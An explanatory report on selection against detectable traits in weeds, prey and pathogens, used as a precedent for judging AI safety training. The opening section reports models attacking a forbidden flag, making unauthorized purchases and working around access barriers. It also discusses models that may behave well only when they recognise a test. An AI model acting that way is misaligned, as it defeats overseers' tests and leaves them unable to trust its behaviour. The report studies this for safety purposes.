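# Selection against detectable traits in biology and institutions as a precedent for AI safety training

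## What does it mean to select against a detectable trait, and why compare it with safety training?

Selection against a detectable trait is the repeated removal or penalising of whatever a detector picks out. Farmers pull up plants that look like weeds, clinics treat patients who test positive, auditors investigate accounts that look wrong, and sports bodies ban athletes whose samples contain a listed drug. The trait they detect is usually not quite the thing they want to remove. A farmer wants to remove plants that compete with the crop, but can judge them only by how they look. Over repeated rounds, the unwanted thing may disappear, or it may survive in a form the detector misses, and the two results can look much the same to the people doing the removing. Companies that build language models (the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants) face the same problem when they train the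 models to stop misbehaving and then test whether the training worked.

The comparison concerns the inference that a model that misbehaved is safe once its developers have trained it to pass their tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document, illustrates this with figures comparing Astra with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One test used the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark, in which a model proves it has broken in by retrieving a string of text called a flag. OpenAI planted a second flag in the system running the test, which was off limits. With production safeguards off, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden flag in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In simulated office work, the rate of unwanted outcomes such as unauthorized purchases or leaked data fell from 18.8% to 3.4%. When the models met a warning or an access barrier, Sol looked for a way around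 it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI concluded that Astra is better aligned, meaning roughly that it does more of what its developers and users intend.

Some people think results like these show that training has changed the tendency itself, so the model behaves better everywhere, including where nobody is looking. There is decent evidence for this in the Astra case. OpenAI built several of the tests after training had finished, and it did not train Astra on planted flags. Its training penalised cheating on other tasks, and the restraint seems to have carried over to an unfamiliar one. In *Does training against misalignment remove it?*, Clymer (2025) suggested that changing what a model is inclined to do may take only a few examples, whereas becoming sneaky in a robust, general way may require new abilities, which usually take many training steps to develop. A model that gets caught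 would then become honest before it learned to be sneaky in this way. This is a hypothesis from a project proposal, and Clymer thought that the experiments done by then provided little evidence about it.

Others read the same results as the work of a filter, which removes the misbehavior that tests and graders catch and leaves the rest. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay that cautiously favors such training, quotes the best-known version of this worry, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2022, that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The newsletter Transformer applied the worry to Astra, which is so aware of being evaluated that it might be behaving well in order to pass. The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* adds that the model could pass many of the published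 tests even if it were not faking anything. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that a filter is possible. It found models that pass standard tests after further training but still misbehave when a prompt resembles their earlier, harmful training data.

The Astra figures cannot settle which reading is right, because both predict fewer failures on tests. They differ about how the model will behave in untested situations. Tests built after training help, because the model cannot have memorized them, but they help less if it can recognize tests in general. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the successor released in November showed more signs of recognizing tests than Astra did, while scoring about the same on most alignment tests. Given the increased recognition, Mowshowitz takes the equal scores as a sign that alignment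 worsened. OpenAI acknowledges that an attack rate of zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

### The terms

This report uses the same terms for weeds, tax fraud and language models. The underlying trait is what the remover wants gone, such as infection, fraud or a model's tendency to deceive. A detector is any person, test or program whose verdict decides what the remover removes or penalises. A visible variant is a form of the underlying trait that the detector usually catches, and a hidden variant is a form that it usually misses. A variant hidden from one detector may be visible to another. For example, a herbicide may kill a weed that a field hand fails to recognise.

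Removal produces selection only when individuals differ in ways that affect their survival and that the next generation inherits. A weed that escapes the weeder because it sprouted behind a fence post doesn't pass on that advantage, so its seeds land in the open and the weeder catches the seedlings the next year. A weed that escapes because its leaves resemble rice leaves produces offspring with the same leaves, which is how barnyard grass became a mimic of rice. Among people, copying can take the place of inheritance, as when a bookkeeper whose trick got through one audit uses it again and tells a colleague. Variants present before the removal begins are called standing variation. Enrichment is a rise in the hidden variant's share of what remains, whether or not its number rises.

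### How a model is trained

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which turn a piece of text into probabilities for what comes next. In pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text through the model in batches. After each batch, gradient descent adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the model's prediction error. Pretraining typically takes most of the computing power and data, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), and it is usually thought to produce a capable text predictor whose values and habits come mainly from later stages. Safety training, which is meant to stop harmful, deceptive or otherwise unwanted behavior, belongs to those later stages and adjusts the weights in the same way but toward a different target. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect good responses and train the model to reproduce them.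 In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and gradient descent makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Both methods change the model's policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it produces each possible response.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a small, clear example in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They taught two fairly small models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint that named a wrong answer, then tried to train the habit out. In the reinforcement version, the model answered each question four times, earning +1 for the true answer and −1 for the planted one. The larger model's cheating rate, measured on questions it could answer correctly without a hint, fell from 70% to about 7%. The same procedure left the smaller model's rate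 at about 75%, but when the researchers put a short round of supervised training first, it fell to about 1%. A likely reason is that the method scores each answer against the average of its group of four, so four equally bad answers give no information about what would be better. Like other forms of selection, the method needs variation to work on. The researchers also found that supervised training often suppressed a behavior only shallowly, and further training easily brought it back.

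Safety training does not breed a population of models. Developers repeatedly adjust a single set of weights, so it is not obvious what the variants are. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests treating cognitive patterns as the variants. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside the model that influences what the model does, and it counts as selected when it gains influence. If a robot earns reward for picking up trash, training strengthens whichever circuits led it to reach for the trash. The reward depends on the behavior, not on the reasons for it. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, concludes that patterns with very different aims can produce the same behavior in training and very different behavior after release. For example, one pattern might avoid cheating, while another avoids cheating where a grader is likely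 to notice. If a competent grader is present throughout training, the two earn the same reward.

Developers also select among whole models, which looks more like weeding. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. It is harder to say whether gradient descent itself is selection in the biologist's sense, but the comparison with weeds can begin without settling that.

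### A weeded field

Suppose a field has 1,000 weeds, of which 990 are visible and 10 look like the crop. Each weeding removes 90% of the visible weeds and 10% of the look-alikes. The table shows the field over three weedings, and fractions of a plant are averages. The last column is for a different field, where the surviving weeds multiply back to 1,000 after each weeding, both kinds at the same rate.

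| Weedings | Visible weeds left | Look-alikes left | Look-alikes' share | Look-alikes if survivors regrow to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1% | 10 |
| 1 | 99 | 9 | 8% | 83 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 8.1 | 45% | 450 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 7.3 | 88% | 880 |

The share moves so fast because a look-alike is nine times as likely as a visible weed to survive a weeding (90% against 10%). The ratio of look-alikes to visible weeds therefore grows ninefold each time:

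ratio after *n* weedings = starting ratio × (hidden survival ÷ visible survival)ⁿ

If a field starts with 10 look-alikes and 990 visible weeds, three weedings leave about 7.4 look-alikes for every visible weed (1/99 × 729). Regrowth doesn't change this ratio as long as both kinds grow back equally well, so look-alikes make up 88% of the weeds in both fields.

Everything else differs. Without regrowth, about 8 weeds remain out of 1,000, and even the look-alikes are down from 10 to 7. Weeding has worked, although someone who examined only the survivors might conclude that it breeds mimics. With regrowth, the field is as weedy as it ever was and holds 88 times as many look-alikes as at the start. The hidden share rises in both cases, but only with regrowth does the farmer end up with more hidden weeds than before. Likewise, we can't conclude that there is more subtle fraud or misbehavior than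 before just because it now makes up most of what remains to be found.

The weeder's own records are a poor way to distinguish the fields. The first weeding removes 892 plants. A fourth weeding in the regrown field would remove about 196, or 78% fewer, even though the number of weeds has not changed. Inferring safety from a falling failure rate has the same problem. The rate counts only what the detector catches, so it falls both when the trait disappears and when the trait shifts into forms the detector misses.

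Looking like the crop may have a concealment cost, which is the growth, money or performance a hidden variant gives up to stay hidden. Suppose the look-alikes set half as many seeds as the other weeds. The ratio of look-alikes to other weeds then grows 4.5-fold per round instead of ninefold, and after three rounds the regrown field holds about 480 look-alikes rather than 880. If the disguise cut their seed to less than a ninth of what the other weeds set, their share would shrink each round, even though the weeder misses nearly all of them.

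### Five conditions

The share of hidden variants rises whenever some exist and the detector catches them less often than visible ones. Their number keeps growing only if five conditions hold, each of which can be checked case by case.

1. Hidden variants exist already or can arise. With no look-alikes in the field and none on the way, weeding either clears it or leaves weeds that the weeder can still see. Misbehavior in language models often does have standing variation behind it. Before He and colleagues taught their models to cheat, the models already switched to the planted answer on 26% and 20% of the questions they could otherwise get right. It is less clear how often a covert form of the behavior is lying ready as well, and Clymer's argument depends on its being rare.

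2. The variants are passed on. In training, whatever one update leaves alone is still there for the next. *Alignment Pretraining* cites work in which models resisted later training and slid back towards tendencies from pretraining, so a habit can outlast a good deal of correction.

3. The detector misses them, and goes on missing them. Anthropic, in its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, warns that training directly on an alignment test could teach a model to pass that test narrowly without behaving better in comparable situations. The company therefore tries to keep its audits and its monitoring of real use out of training, so that the detector that judges the model is not the one that shaped it.

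4. The underlying trait still pays. A disguised weed still gets the water and light meant for the rice, and a disguised fraud still makes money. In the cheating experiment this condition failed by design, because the planted answer cost a point however the model arrived at it. Anthropic aimed at something similar when it added training tasks against overreach by Mythos Preview. Those tasks reward the model only for avoiding the unwanted behavior. They give nothing for finishing the job, since a reward for finishing could favor a more covert way of overstepping.

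5. Concealment costs less than giving the trait up. A weed has no such choice, because it cannot turn into rice, and its line either passes for the crop or dies out. A firm can stop cheating, and gradient descent can change a policy outright, so for them the price of hiding has to be set against the price of going straight. Clymer's hypothesis is in effect a bet that this condition fails in safety training, with honesty a few examples away and reliable concealment many training steps away.

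## What happened to weeds and prey when the visible ones were removed?

The weeded field in the table is invented, but something similar seems to have happened in China's rice paddies. Barnyard grass, one of the worst weeds of rice, is usually easy to spot because it sprawls along the ground and has red or purple stems. The paddies also contain a form with upright growth, green stems and compact leaves. Farmers have traditionally weeded by hand, and they have trouble telling this form's seedlings from rice.

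### Weeds that pass for the crop

In many aspects of its growth and development, the rice mimic is more like rice than like its close relative, common barnyard grass. By 1983 botanists had proposed hand-weeding as the main cause, but comparing living plants could not show when the mimic arose or what it came from. Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019) describes how researchers investigated those questions by sequencing the genomes of 328 barnyard grass samples from the Yangtze basin. They sorted the samples into mimetic, non-mimetic and mixed groups. The mimics had a smaller tiller angle, which means their side shoots grow closer to vertical, as rice shoots do.

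The mimics descend from the non-mimetic population and split from it about 1,000 years ago. They are also less genetically diverse, which suggests a bottleneck, a period when only a few plants left descendants. The parts of the genome that show signs of selection contain 87 genes with a likely role in plant architecture, including *LAZY1*, a key gene for tiller angle. These genes are only candidates, because neighbouring genes are often inherited together and selection on one can leave signs in the others. The difference in form between mimics and non-mimics is inherited. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, a post by one of the researchers, reports that the team grew more than 800 samples side by side in one experimental paddy, so differences in soil or water can't explain it.

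The genomes are good evidence that something favored rice-like plants, but the case that it was hand-weeding rests on the traits and the timing. The resemblance is strongest in seedlings and includes stem color, which a weeder can see. The split also falls around the Song dynasty, when the region's population was growing fast and farmers had begun to plant a quick-maturing rice that gave two harvests a year. Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* suggests that weeding may have intensified as a result. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the study, speculates that mechanized rice farming may explain why the mimic never became widespread in the southern Mississippi valley, although common barnyard grass is a major weed in the United States. But the two regions differ in many other ways. Upright growth might also help a weed reach the light in a dense stand of rice,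 but a green stem has no obvious benefit except against weeders, so hand-weeding remains the most likely cause.

Two species of barnyard grass may mimic rice. *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) treats *oryzicola*, the name botanists gave the mimic in 1983, as a separate species from the mimic in the 2019 study. It also notes that barnyard grasses are so hard to tell apart that people often use their names indiscriminately. If rice mimicry evolved twice, it is less likely to have been a fluke.

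Biologists call this Vavilovian mimicry, after the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov, who proposed in the 1930s that weeds come to resemble crops by adapting to farming. In their terms, the crop is the model, the weed is the mimic, and the operator is whoever or whatever tells the two apart. The operator is a detector, and it can sort by traits other than appearance. Farmers used to clean flax seed by winnowing, which separates seeds by how far they travel in moving air. False flax, a relative of mustard that grew as a weed among flax, evolved a form whose seeds travel about as far as flax seeds do. A person could tell the two seeds apart at a glance, but the winnowing machine left the false flax in with the crop, and farmers sowed it again the next year.

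A disguise of this kind can be genetically simple. Common vetch normally has round seeds, but a flat-seeded form contaminates lentils because farmers can't separate its seeds from the crop. When botanists crossed the two forms of vetch, the second generation had about three round-seeded plants for every flat-seeded one, the pattern a single gene produces. This bears on Clymer's suggestion that concealment takes many training steps to learn. One genetic change was enough to get past one sorting process, though Clymer had in mind a general ability to deceive, which is much harder to acquire.

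Rye shows that a weed that imitates crops can also become a useful crop itself. Vavilov thought that rye began as a weed of wheat and barley. Farmers pulled up the rye they could recognize, and their harvests favored plants that held on to their grain, so rye became more like a cereal crop. Where winters were harsh and soils poor, it outgrew the wheat, and people began to plant it deliberately. Rye remained a separate species but acquired the features that made wheat worth growing. Very few weeds have become crops this way. It can happen when the features that help a weed survive weeding and harvest are also the ones the farmer wants.

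### Prey that became harder to find

Nobody can rerun the history of barnyard grass without the weeders, but an experiment with virtual prey allows that kind of comparison. Bond and Kamil (2002), in *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, had four blue jays hunt for digital moths, which were small grey triangles on a speckled computer screen. A string of code served as each moth's chromosome and set its wing pattern. Each day the jays searched for a population of 200 moths, shown one at a time and mixed with 200 empty screens. A jay that pecked a moth got a food pellet. Moths that the jays overlooked were 2.5 times as likely to breed as the average moth they found, and the program added random mutations to the offspring. The researchers ran the experiment three times from the same starting population, for 100 generations each time.

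They compared the hunted lines with two sets of control lines that evolved without birds. In one set, moths bred at random. In the other, a formula based on the jays' average performance favored moths that were hard to see, regardless of how common their pattern was. The second set was meant to separate the advantage of camouflage from that of being unusual.

| | At the start | Hunted lines, last five generations | Compared with random breeding | Compared with the formula |
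|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match to background (index) | 0.47 | 0.60 | Higher in all three lines | Lower |
| Variety of wing patterns | 0.27 | 0.53 | Higher in two of three lines | Higher in all three lines |

Hunting therefore made the moths both better camouflaged and more varied. The variety arose because a jay finds a well-hidden moth more easily if it resembles the last one the jay caught, so among the best-camouflaged moths, the unusual ones escaped most often. In an earlier experiment with fixed wing patterns, Bond and Kamil had added a moth so well hidden and so distinctive that the jays rarely found it, and it drove every other pattern extinct.

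The jays' accuracy barely changed over the 100 generations of each line, even though the moths became harder to see. The birds seem to have searched more carefully when most of the moths were well hidden. Someone who tracked only the birds' success rate would have missed the change in the moths. We can't tell from the experiment whether hunting might have wiped the moths out, because the program restored the population to 200 each generation. Camouflage also had no disadvantages for the moths in this experiment.

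Male field crickets in Hawaii attract females by rubbing their wings together to sing, so silence makes it harder to find a mate. But a parasitic fly from North America, first recorded in Hawaii in 1989, follows the song and deposits larvae that eat the cricket from the inside. In the 1990s the flies were parasitizing a third of the crickets on the island of Kauai, the science writer Milius reported. The biologist Marlene Zuk heard only one male calling there in 2001 and none in 2003, but on the second visit Zuk saw more crickets than there had been for years. Most of the males had wings that could no longer make the sound. According to *Rapid parallel adaptation despite gene flow in silent crickets*, a mutation called flatwing had spread from none of the males to over 95% in 20 to 30 generations, and it later reached 100%.

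*Temporal genomics in Hawaiian crickets reveals compensatory intragenomic coadaptation during adaptive evolution* notes that the fly had been on Kauai for more than a decade before the mutation that silences the crickets appeared. During those years the fly exerted strong selection against song, but there was no silent variant for selection to favor.

Silent males still mate, partly by exploiting other males' song. *Sexual signal loss* found that they move towards singing males, settle nearby and intercept the females that the song attracts. This works only while some males still sing. *Responses of intended and unintended receivers to a novel sexual signal* found that Hawaiian females are also far less insistent on song than females elsewhere, which made song easier to lose. Even females from places without the fly will sometimes mate with a silent male, so some of this tolerance predates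 the fly.

Rayner, Yusuf and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic signatures of adaptation across a landscape of crickets*, estimated what silence gains and costs at 11 sites. Traps that played cricket song attracted 415 flies, while the same number of silent traps attracted one. From the attack rates, the researchers estimated that protection from the fly makes a silent male about 2.08 times as fit as a singer. An earlier study had put a silent male's success with females at 0.61 of a singer's. Multiplying the two gives the net effect:

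2.08 × 0.61 ≈ 1.27

On average, then, a silent male does about 1.27 times as well as a singer, though this estimate borrows some figures, such as adult lifespan, from related species. Concealment helps only where the risk of detection outweighs the drawbacks of hiding, so the ratio varies a lot by place. It ranges from 0.61 at a site with hardly any flies, where many males still sing, to 2.26 at the site where silence helps most.

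Rayner and colleagues found genetic evidence that the crickets' breeding population fell sharply after the fly arrived and kept falling even as the silent variant took over. The continued decline may be partly because silence makes it harder to find a mate.

### When the visible trait is the target

During Mozambique's civil war, from 1977 to 1992, armies on both sides killed elephants for ivory in Gorongosa National Park. In *Ivory poaching and the rapid evolution of tusklessness in African elephants*, Campbell-Staton, Arnold and colleagues (2021) used old film and recent surveys to compare the elephants before and after the war. The share of females without tusks rose from 18.5% before the war, in a sample of about fifty, to 50.9% afterwards. The researchers estimated that tuskless females were about five times as likely to survive as tusked ones. In simulations where both kinds survived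 equally well, an increase this large was extremely unlikely.

In both the elephants and the crickets, hunters pursued a conspicuous trait and it became rarer. But a silent cricket can still feed the fly's larvae, whereas a tuskless elephant has no ivory to take. Because the poachers wanted the tusk itself, the only elephants that escaped their notice were ones that really lacked it. The poachers weren't trying to rid the park of tusks, but if they had been, every tuskless elephant would have counted as a success.

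Some females were already tuskless before the war, so selection acted on existing variation, which it did not do in the crickets. The trait seems to depend mainly on a gene on the X chromosome that kills males who inherit it. About two-thirds of the surviving young of tuskless mothers are female, as one would expect if half the sons die before birth. Only about half of the daughters are tuskless, which helps explain why the tuskless share fell back to 33% among females born after the war, still well above its prewar level.

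The elephants also show that a trait can become more common in a population even as the number of animals with it falls. The park's population fell from 2,542 in 1972 to 242 in 2000. The tuskless share of surveyed females nearly tripled, but if half the elephants were female and the surveyed shares held for all females, the number of tuskless females fell by about three-quarters, from about 235 to about 62.

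Some safety training is like poaching in that the visible trait is itself the target. If developers object to a model's rude language, a model that never produces it no longer has the problem. A tendency to deceive is more like the case of the cricket, because training can remove the deceptive behavior and leave the tendency in place.

### Will camera-guided weeders breed mimics?

Mechanized farms may soon go back to removing weeds by sight. Cameras mounted on sprayers or drones photograph the plants, and an algorithm directs herbicide only at those it classes as weeds. In *Weed Look-Alikes Could Pose Threat to Camera-Based Weed Detection*, an article from the weed-management network GROW, weed scientist Guy Coleman argues that if human weeders bred a weed that mimics rice, algorithms could do the same. He is more worried about the algorithms because farmers will use them more often and over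 much larger areas.

For a 2024 doctoral thesis, *Opportunities and constraints for image-based weed recognition in large-scale production systems*, Coleman selected annual ryegrass for its resemblance to wheat. Its form shifted towards wheat within two generations. The heritability was 0.43, meaning roughly that if parents looked more like wheat than the average plant did, their offspring kept a little under half of that difference. So ryegrass has the heritable variation it would need to evolve a closer resemblance to wheat. The experiment doesn't show that mimics have spread on farms that use the cameras.

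In the GROW article, Eugene Law, a weed ecologist at Ohio State University, argues for the machines because computers don't get tired or bored, so they make fewer mistakes, and because they can use infrared and other wavelengths that people can't see. But making fewer mistakes helps against mimicry only if the machines also miss fewer look-alikes. Otherwise, it could speed mimicry up. In the imaginary field of 1,000 weeds, the weeder missed 10% of the visible ones. Suppose a camera misses only 1% of them but is just as easily fooled by look-alikes. After one pass it leaves about 19 weeds instead of 108, but the ratio of look-alikes to visible weeds grows 90-fold with each pass instead of ninefold.

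That strengthens Law's point about extra wavelengths. A ryegrass plant with wheat-like leaves may still reflect infrared light differently, and it would then have to match wheat in infrared too. Coleman advises combining several methods of control, as farmers already have to do because weeds evolve resistance to herbicides. But Coleman warns that the methods must not all depend on the same algorithm. If one program decides where to spray and where to hoe, a weed it fails to detect escapes both.

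## Can a disease evolve to pass the test used to find it?

A diagnostic test can select among microbes, much as a weeder does among plants, if doctors treat only the patients who test positive. Treatment clears the infections that the test detects, while those it misses remain and can spread. This seems to have happened with malaria in the Horn of Africa and with chlamydia, a sexually transmitted bacterial infection, in Sweden. In both places, a microbe lost the protein or stretch of DNA that the test detects and kept infecting people.

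### Malaria parasites without the target protein

Rapid tests let health workers diagnose malaria from a drop of blood in about 20 minutes, without a laboratory. In Africa, most of the tests for *Plasmodium falciparum*, the parasite behind most malaria deaths, contain antibodies that bind to HRP2, a protein the parasite releases into the blood. Parasites that have lost the gene for HRP2 don't make the protein, but they may still test positive because the antibodies often bind to a similar protein called HRP3. These tests miss parasites that lack both genes.

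Ethiopian policy is to give malaria drugs only after a positive rapid test or a diagnosis by microscope, and most clinics have only the rapid test. Feleke, Reichert and colleagues (2021), in *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia*, surveyed 12,572 people with malaria symptoms at 108 health facilities near the borders with Eritrea, Sudan and South Sudan. Each person took two rapid tests. Both detect HRP2, and one also detects a second parasite protein, lactate dehydrogenase (LDH). Of the 2,714 people who tested positive for *P. falciparum*, 361 (13.3%) were positive for LDH but negative for HRP2 on both tests. The researchers then looked for the HRP2 gene in some of these infections and found it missing in 72.7% of them. Multiplying the two gives the share of all cases that HRP2 tests would miss because of the missing gene:

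13.3% × 72.7% ≈ 9.7%

The estimate varied from 1.1% in Gambella, in the southwest, to 14.9% in Tigray, in the north.

The DNA around the missing gene can show whether these parasites were spreading, which a survey at one point in time can't. When a mutation spreads quickly, the DNA next to it spreads with it unchanged. Over many generations, parasites swap DNA and the shared stretch breaks up. Feleke and colleagues estimated a 97% chance that two parasites without the HRP2 gene would match along an entire stretch of 28,000 DNA letters beside the missing gene. Parasites that still had the gene stopped matching after a short distance. All the parasites without the HRP2 gene had also lost the same piece of chromosome. These findings are strong evidence that a single mutation had recently spread under strong selection. The DNA around missing HRP3 genes was much more varied, so those losses are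 probably older and arose several times.

The researchers therefore suggest that parasites without HRP3 were already common when testing and treatment began to favor those that had lost HRP2 too. Older samples support this. Woldearegai, Krüger and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009*, analyzed 74 infections from the year before the World Health Organization (WHO) began to urge countries to test before treating. Two of the parasites lacked both genes, and another 21 (28%) lacked only HRP3. Unlike the silent crickets of Kauai, the parasites therefore had a head start. Some already lacked both genes before the tests came into wide use, and more than a quarter of those sampled were one deletion away.

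The two Ethiopian studies do not establish that the share rose from 2.7% to 9.7%. The 2.7% comes from two infections out of 74, which is compatible with a true share from under 1% to about 9%, and most of the 2009 samples came from a part of the country that the later survey did not cover. Ethiopia had also introduced rapid tests in 2004, so some selection may have begun by 2009.

Testing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Losing HRP3 alone doesn't hide a parasite from the tests, so something else must have made that loss common. In Peru, parasites without the HRP2 gene became more common while doctors still diagnosed malaria mainly by microscope. Feleke and colleagues suggest that HRP2 may make the disease more severe, in which case people carrying parasites without it might feel less ill and be less likely to seek treatment. The deletions also remove neighboring genes, and losing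 one of those could help the parasite. Drug resistance may also have contributed. *Increasing Prevalence of Artemisinin-Resistant HRP2-Negative Malaria in Eritrea* (2023) reports that 16.9% of parasites with one resistance mutation lacked both HRP genes.

### Eritrea changes its test

Eritrea introduced HRP2 rapid tests for malaria in 2006. By 2014 health facilities were reporting patients whose malaria was visible under a microscope but missed by the rapid tests, even though the tests passed laboratory checks. *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum Lacking Histidine-Rich Protein* (2018) reports on 50 patients studied at two hospitals in March 2016. The parasites lacked the HRP2 gene in 21 of 26 infections at Ghindae (81%) and 10 of 24 at Massawa (42%). The HRP2 test missed all 31 of these infections and detected the other 19, while a test for LDH detected all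 50. A few months later, Eritrea became the first African country to withdraw HRP2 tests nationwide.

*Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes* (Mihreteab, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that in 2019 the gene was missing in only 9.4% of 715 infections from nine other health facilities. This lower figure may reflect where the samples came from rather than a decline in the hidden parasites once they lost their advantage. Ghindae and Massawa had too few malaria patients in 2019 to provide any samples, and researchers had picked them in 2016 partly because their region was reporting so many missed cases. The share also varied widely among the nine facilities, from none to 29.5%. A fairer comparison is within one zone, Gash Barka, where the share was 10.8% in 2013–14 and 6.4% in 2019. That suggests a modest decline at most, and differences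 in sampling or laboratory methods could account for it.

If the decline is real, it would suggest that lacking HRP2 makes parasites less able to survive or spread when the test isn't used. Withdrawing the test only removes the advantage of going undetected, so without such a disadvantage, the shares of parasites with and without HRP2 should stay roughly the same.

WHO advises countries to change malaria tests when gene loss makes the tests miss more than 5% of cases. *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2* (Watson, Tran and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found parasites without the HRP2 gene in 40 of the 47 countries surveyed. Only Eritrea, Djibouti and Ethiopia had changed tests because of the missing gene. According to WHO's *Response plan to pfhrp2 gene deletions, second edition*, the loss is common enough to require a change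 only in parts of South America and the Horn of Africa. Countries that wanted to switch had few good alternatives until April 2026, when WHO added three to its list of quality-assured tests (*A significant milestone in the fight against malaria*, 2026).

### Chlamydia in Sweden

In 2006 the number of recorded chlamydia cases in Halland, on Sweden's west coast, unexpectedly fell by 25%. Researchers who investigated found a new strain that two widely used tests, made by Roche and Abbott, could not detect. Both tests work by copying a particular stretch of the bacterium's plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from its chromosome. The new strain had lost 377 DNA letters from the plasmid, including the stretch that both tests copy. A third test, from Becton Dickinson, targets a different part of the plasmid and still worked.

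Swedish counties had chosen their tests before anyone knew about the strain, so comparing them is a natural experiment. In *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden*, Herrmann, Törner and colleagues (2008) compared the share of positive results in the first half of each year, then measured how common the variant was in 12 counties.

| Test in use | Positive, 2004 | Positive, 2005 | Positive, 2006 | Variant's share of infections, 2006–07 |
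|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roche or Abbott | 7.8% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 20–64%, depending on county |
| Becton Dickinson | 7.9% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 7–19%, depending on county |

The steady rate in the Becton Dickinson counties makes it unlikely that chlamydia was becoming rarer in the others. The variant was also more common where the tests missed it, as one would expect if failed testing was helping it spread. It reached the Becton Dickinson counties too, presumably because people have partners across county borders. Herrmann and colleagues cite an estimate that about 8,000 infections went undetected in 2006.

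The counties did not choose their tests at random, however, and the variant may have started in a county that used Roche or Abbott tests. It accounted for up to 78% of infections in parts of Dalarna county, which led Herrmann and colleagues to wonder whether it also had a biological advantage. Later laboratory work found no sign of one. *The Swedish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis* (2011), a review, concludes that the variant is about as fit as ordinary strains and attributes its spread to the tests that missed it.

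After laboratories changed their methods, reported cases jumped from 32,555 in 2006 to 47,099 in 2007. *Repeat infection with Chlamydia trachomatis*, a study of patients at a Stockholm clinic, notes that people interpreted the jump as a catch-up effect. Between 2007 and 2015, the variant's share of infections fell from 56% to 6.5% in two counties that had used Roche's test, and from 19% to 5.2% in two that had used Becton Dickinson's. In a region of 1.1 million people, the number of variant infections fell while the number of ordinary ones barely changed.

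As with malaria in Eritrea, detecting both kinds equally well should have stopped the variant's share from rising, but it doesn't explain why the share fell so far. The change that hid the variant from the test may have reduced its fitness in a way the laboratory work missed. Or travelers may have kept bringing in ordinary strains from abroad, where the variant was very rare. The decline in the Becton Dickinson counties is easier to explain, because they had probably been getting much of the variant from neighboring counties.

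### What a second target does

In Finland a second test exposed a new hidden variant much sooner. *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test* (Rantakokko-Jalava, Hokynar and colleagues, 2019) describes a patient in Turku who kept testing negative although the patient's partner had chlamydia. In February 2019 a sample the patient gave for a broader panel of tests was clearly positive. The laboratory began rechecking samples with a test for a different gene. Over three weeks in March, it found 98 chlamydia infections, 15 of which were detected only by this second test. Samples from ten such patients all had the same single-letter change in the gene that the original test targets.

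Laboratories watch the share of positive tests as a check on quality, but in Turku that share had not fallen, so a laboratory waiting for a drop like the one in Halland would have missed the variant. The strength of the original test's signal did offer a clue. Most negative samples gave a signal below 10 units, and a sample needed 100 to be labeled positive. Of 15 samples with signals between 20 and 84, 13 contained chlamydia, though the machine had labeled most samples in that range simply as negative.

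A second target also removes the hidden variant's advantage, as the formula for the weeded field shows. Suppose doctors find and cure 30% of visible infections before they spread, but no hidden ones. The ratio of hidden to visible infections then grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, with each round of transmission. If 2 in 74 infections are hidden at the start, as in the 2009 Ethiopian samples, about half are hidden after ten rounds. If a second target lets doctors find both kinds equally often, the factor is 0.7 ÷ 0.7 = 1, and the hidden share stays at 2 in 74.

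The numbers are invented, but *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum Lacking Histidine-Rich Protein* cites a mathematical model with a similar result. In the model, relying on HRP2 alone strongly favors parasites without the gene, but using tests that combine HRP2 with LDH does not. In practice, the benefit depends on how well the tests detect the second target, and Feleke and colleagues note that LDH tests have performed poorly in several rounds of WHO testing. If testing for the second target caught hidden infections only half as often as testing for the first catches visible ones, the hidden share in the example would still reach about 16% after ten rounds.

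Selection depends on which test result decides treatment. Eritrea now tests patients for LDH first and gives those who test positive a second test, which includes HRP2, to distinguish *P. falciparum* from other malaria parasites. The second test can still miss a parasite without HRP2, but the health worker already knows from the first that the patient has malaria.

Using two tests is not enough if the same mutation can make both fail. One deletion hid the Swedish strain from tests made by two separate companies, Roche and Abbott. Hologic, which makes the test that failed in Finland, responded by adding a second chlamydia target. *Sensitivity, specificity, inclusivity and exclusivity of the updated Aptima Combo 2 assay* (Unemo, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the new version detected all 170 samples of four variants that could escape the old one, and 486 of 488 samples of ordinary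 chlamydia. But both targets are in the same gene, so they are less independent than targets in different genes would be.

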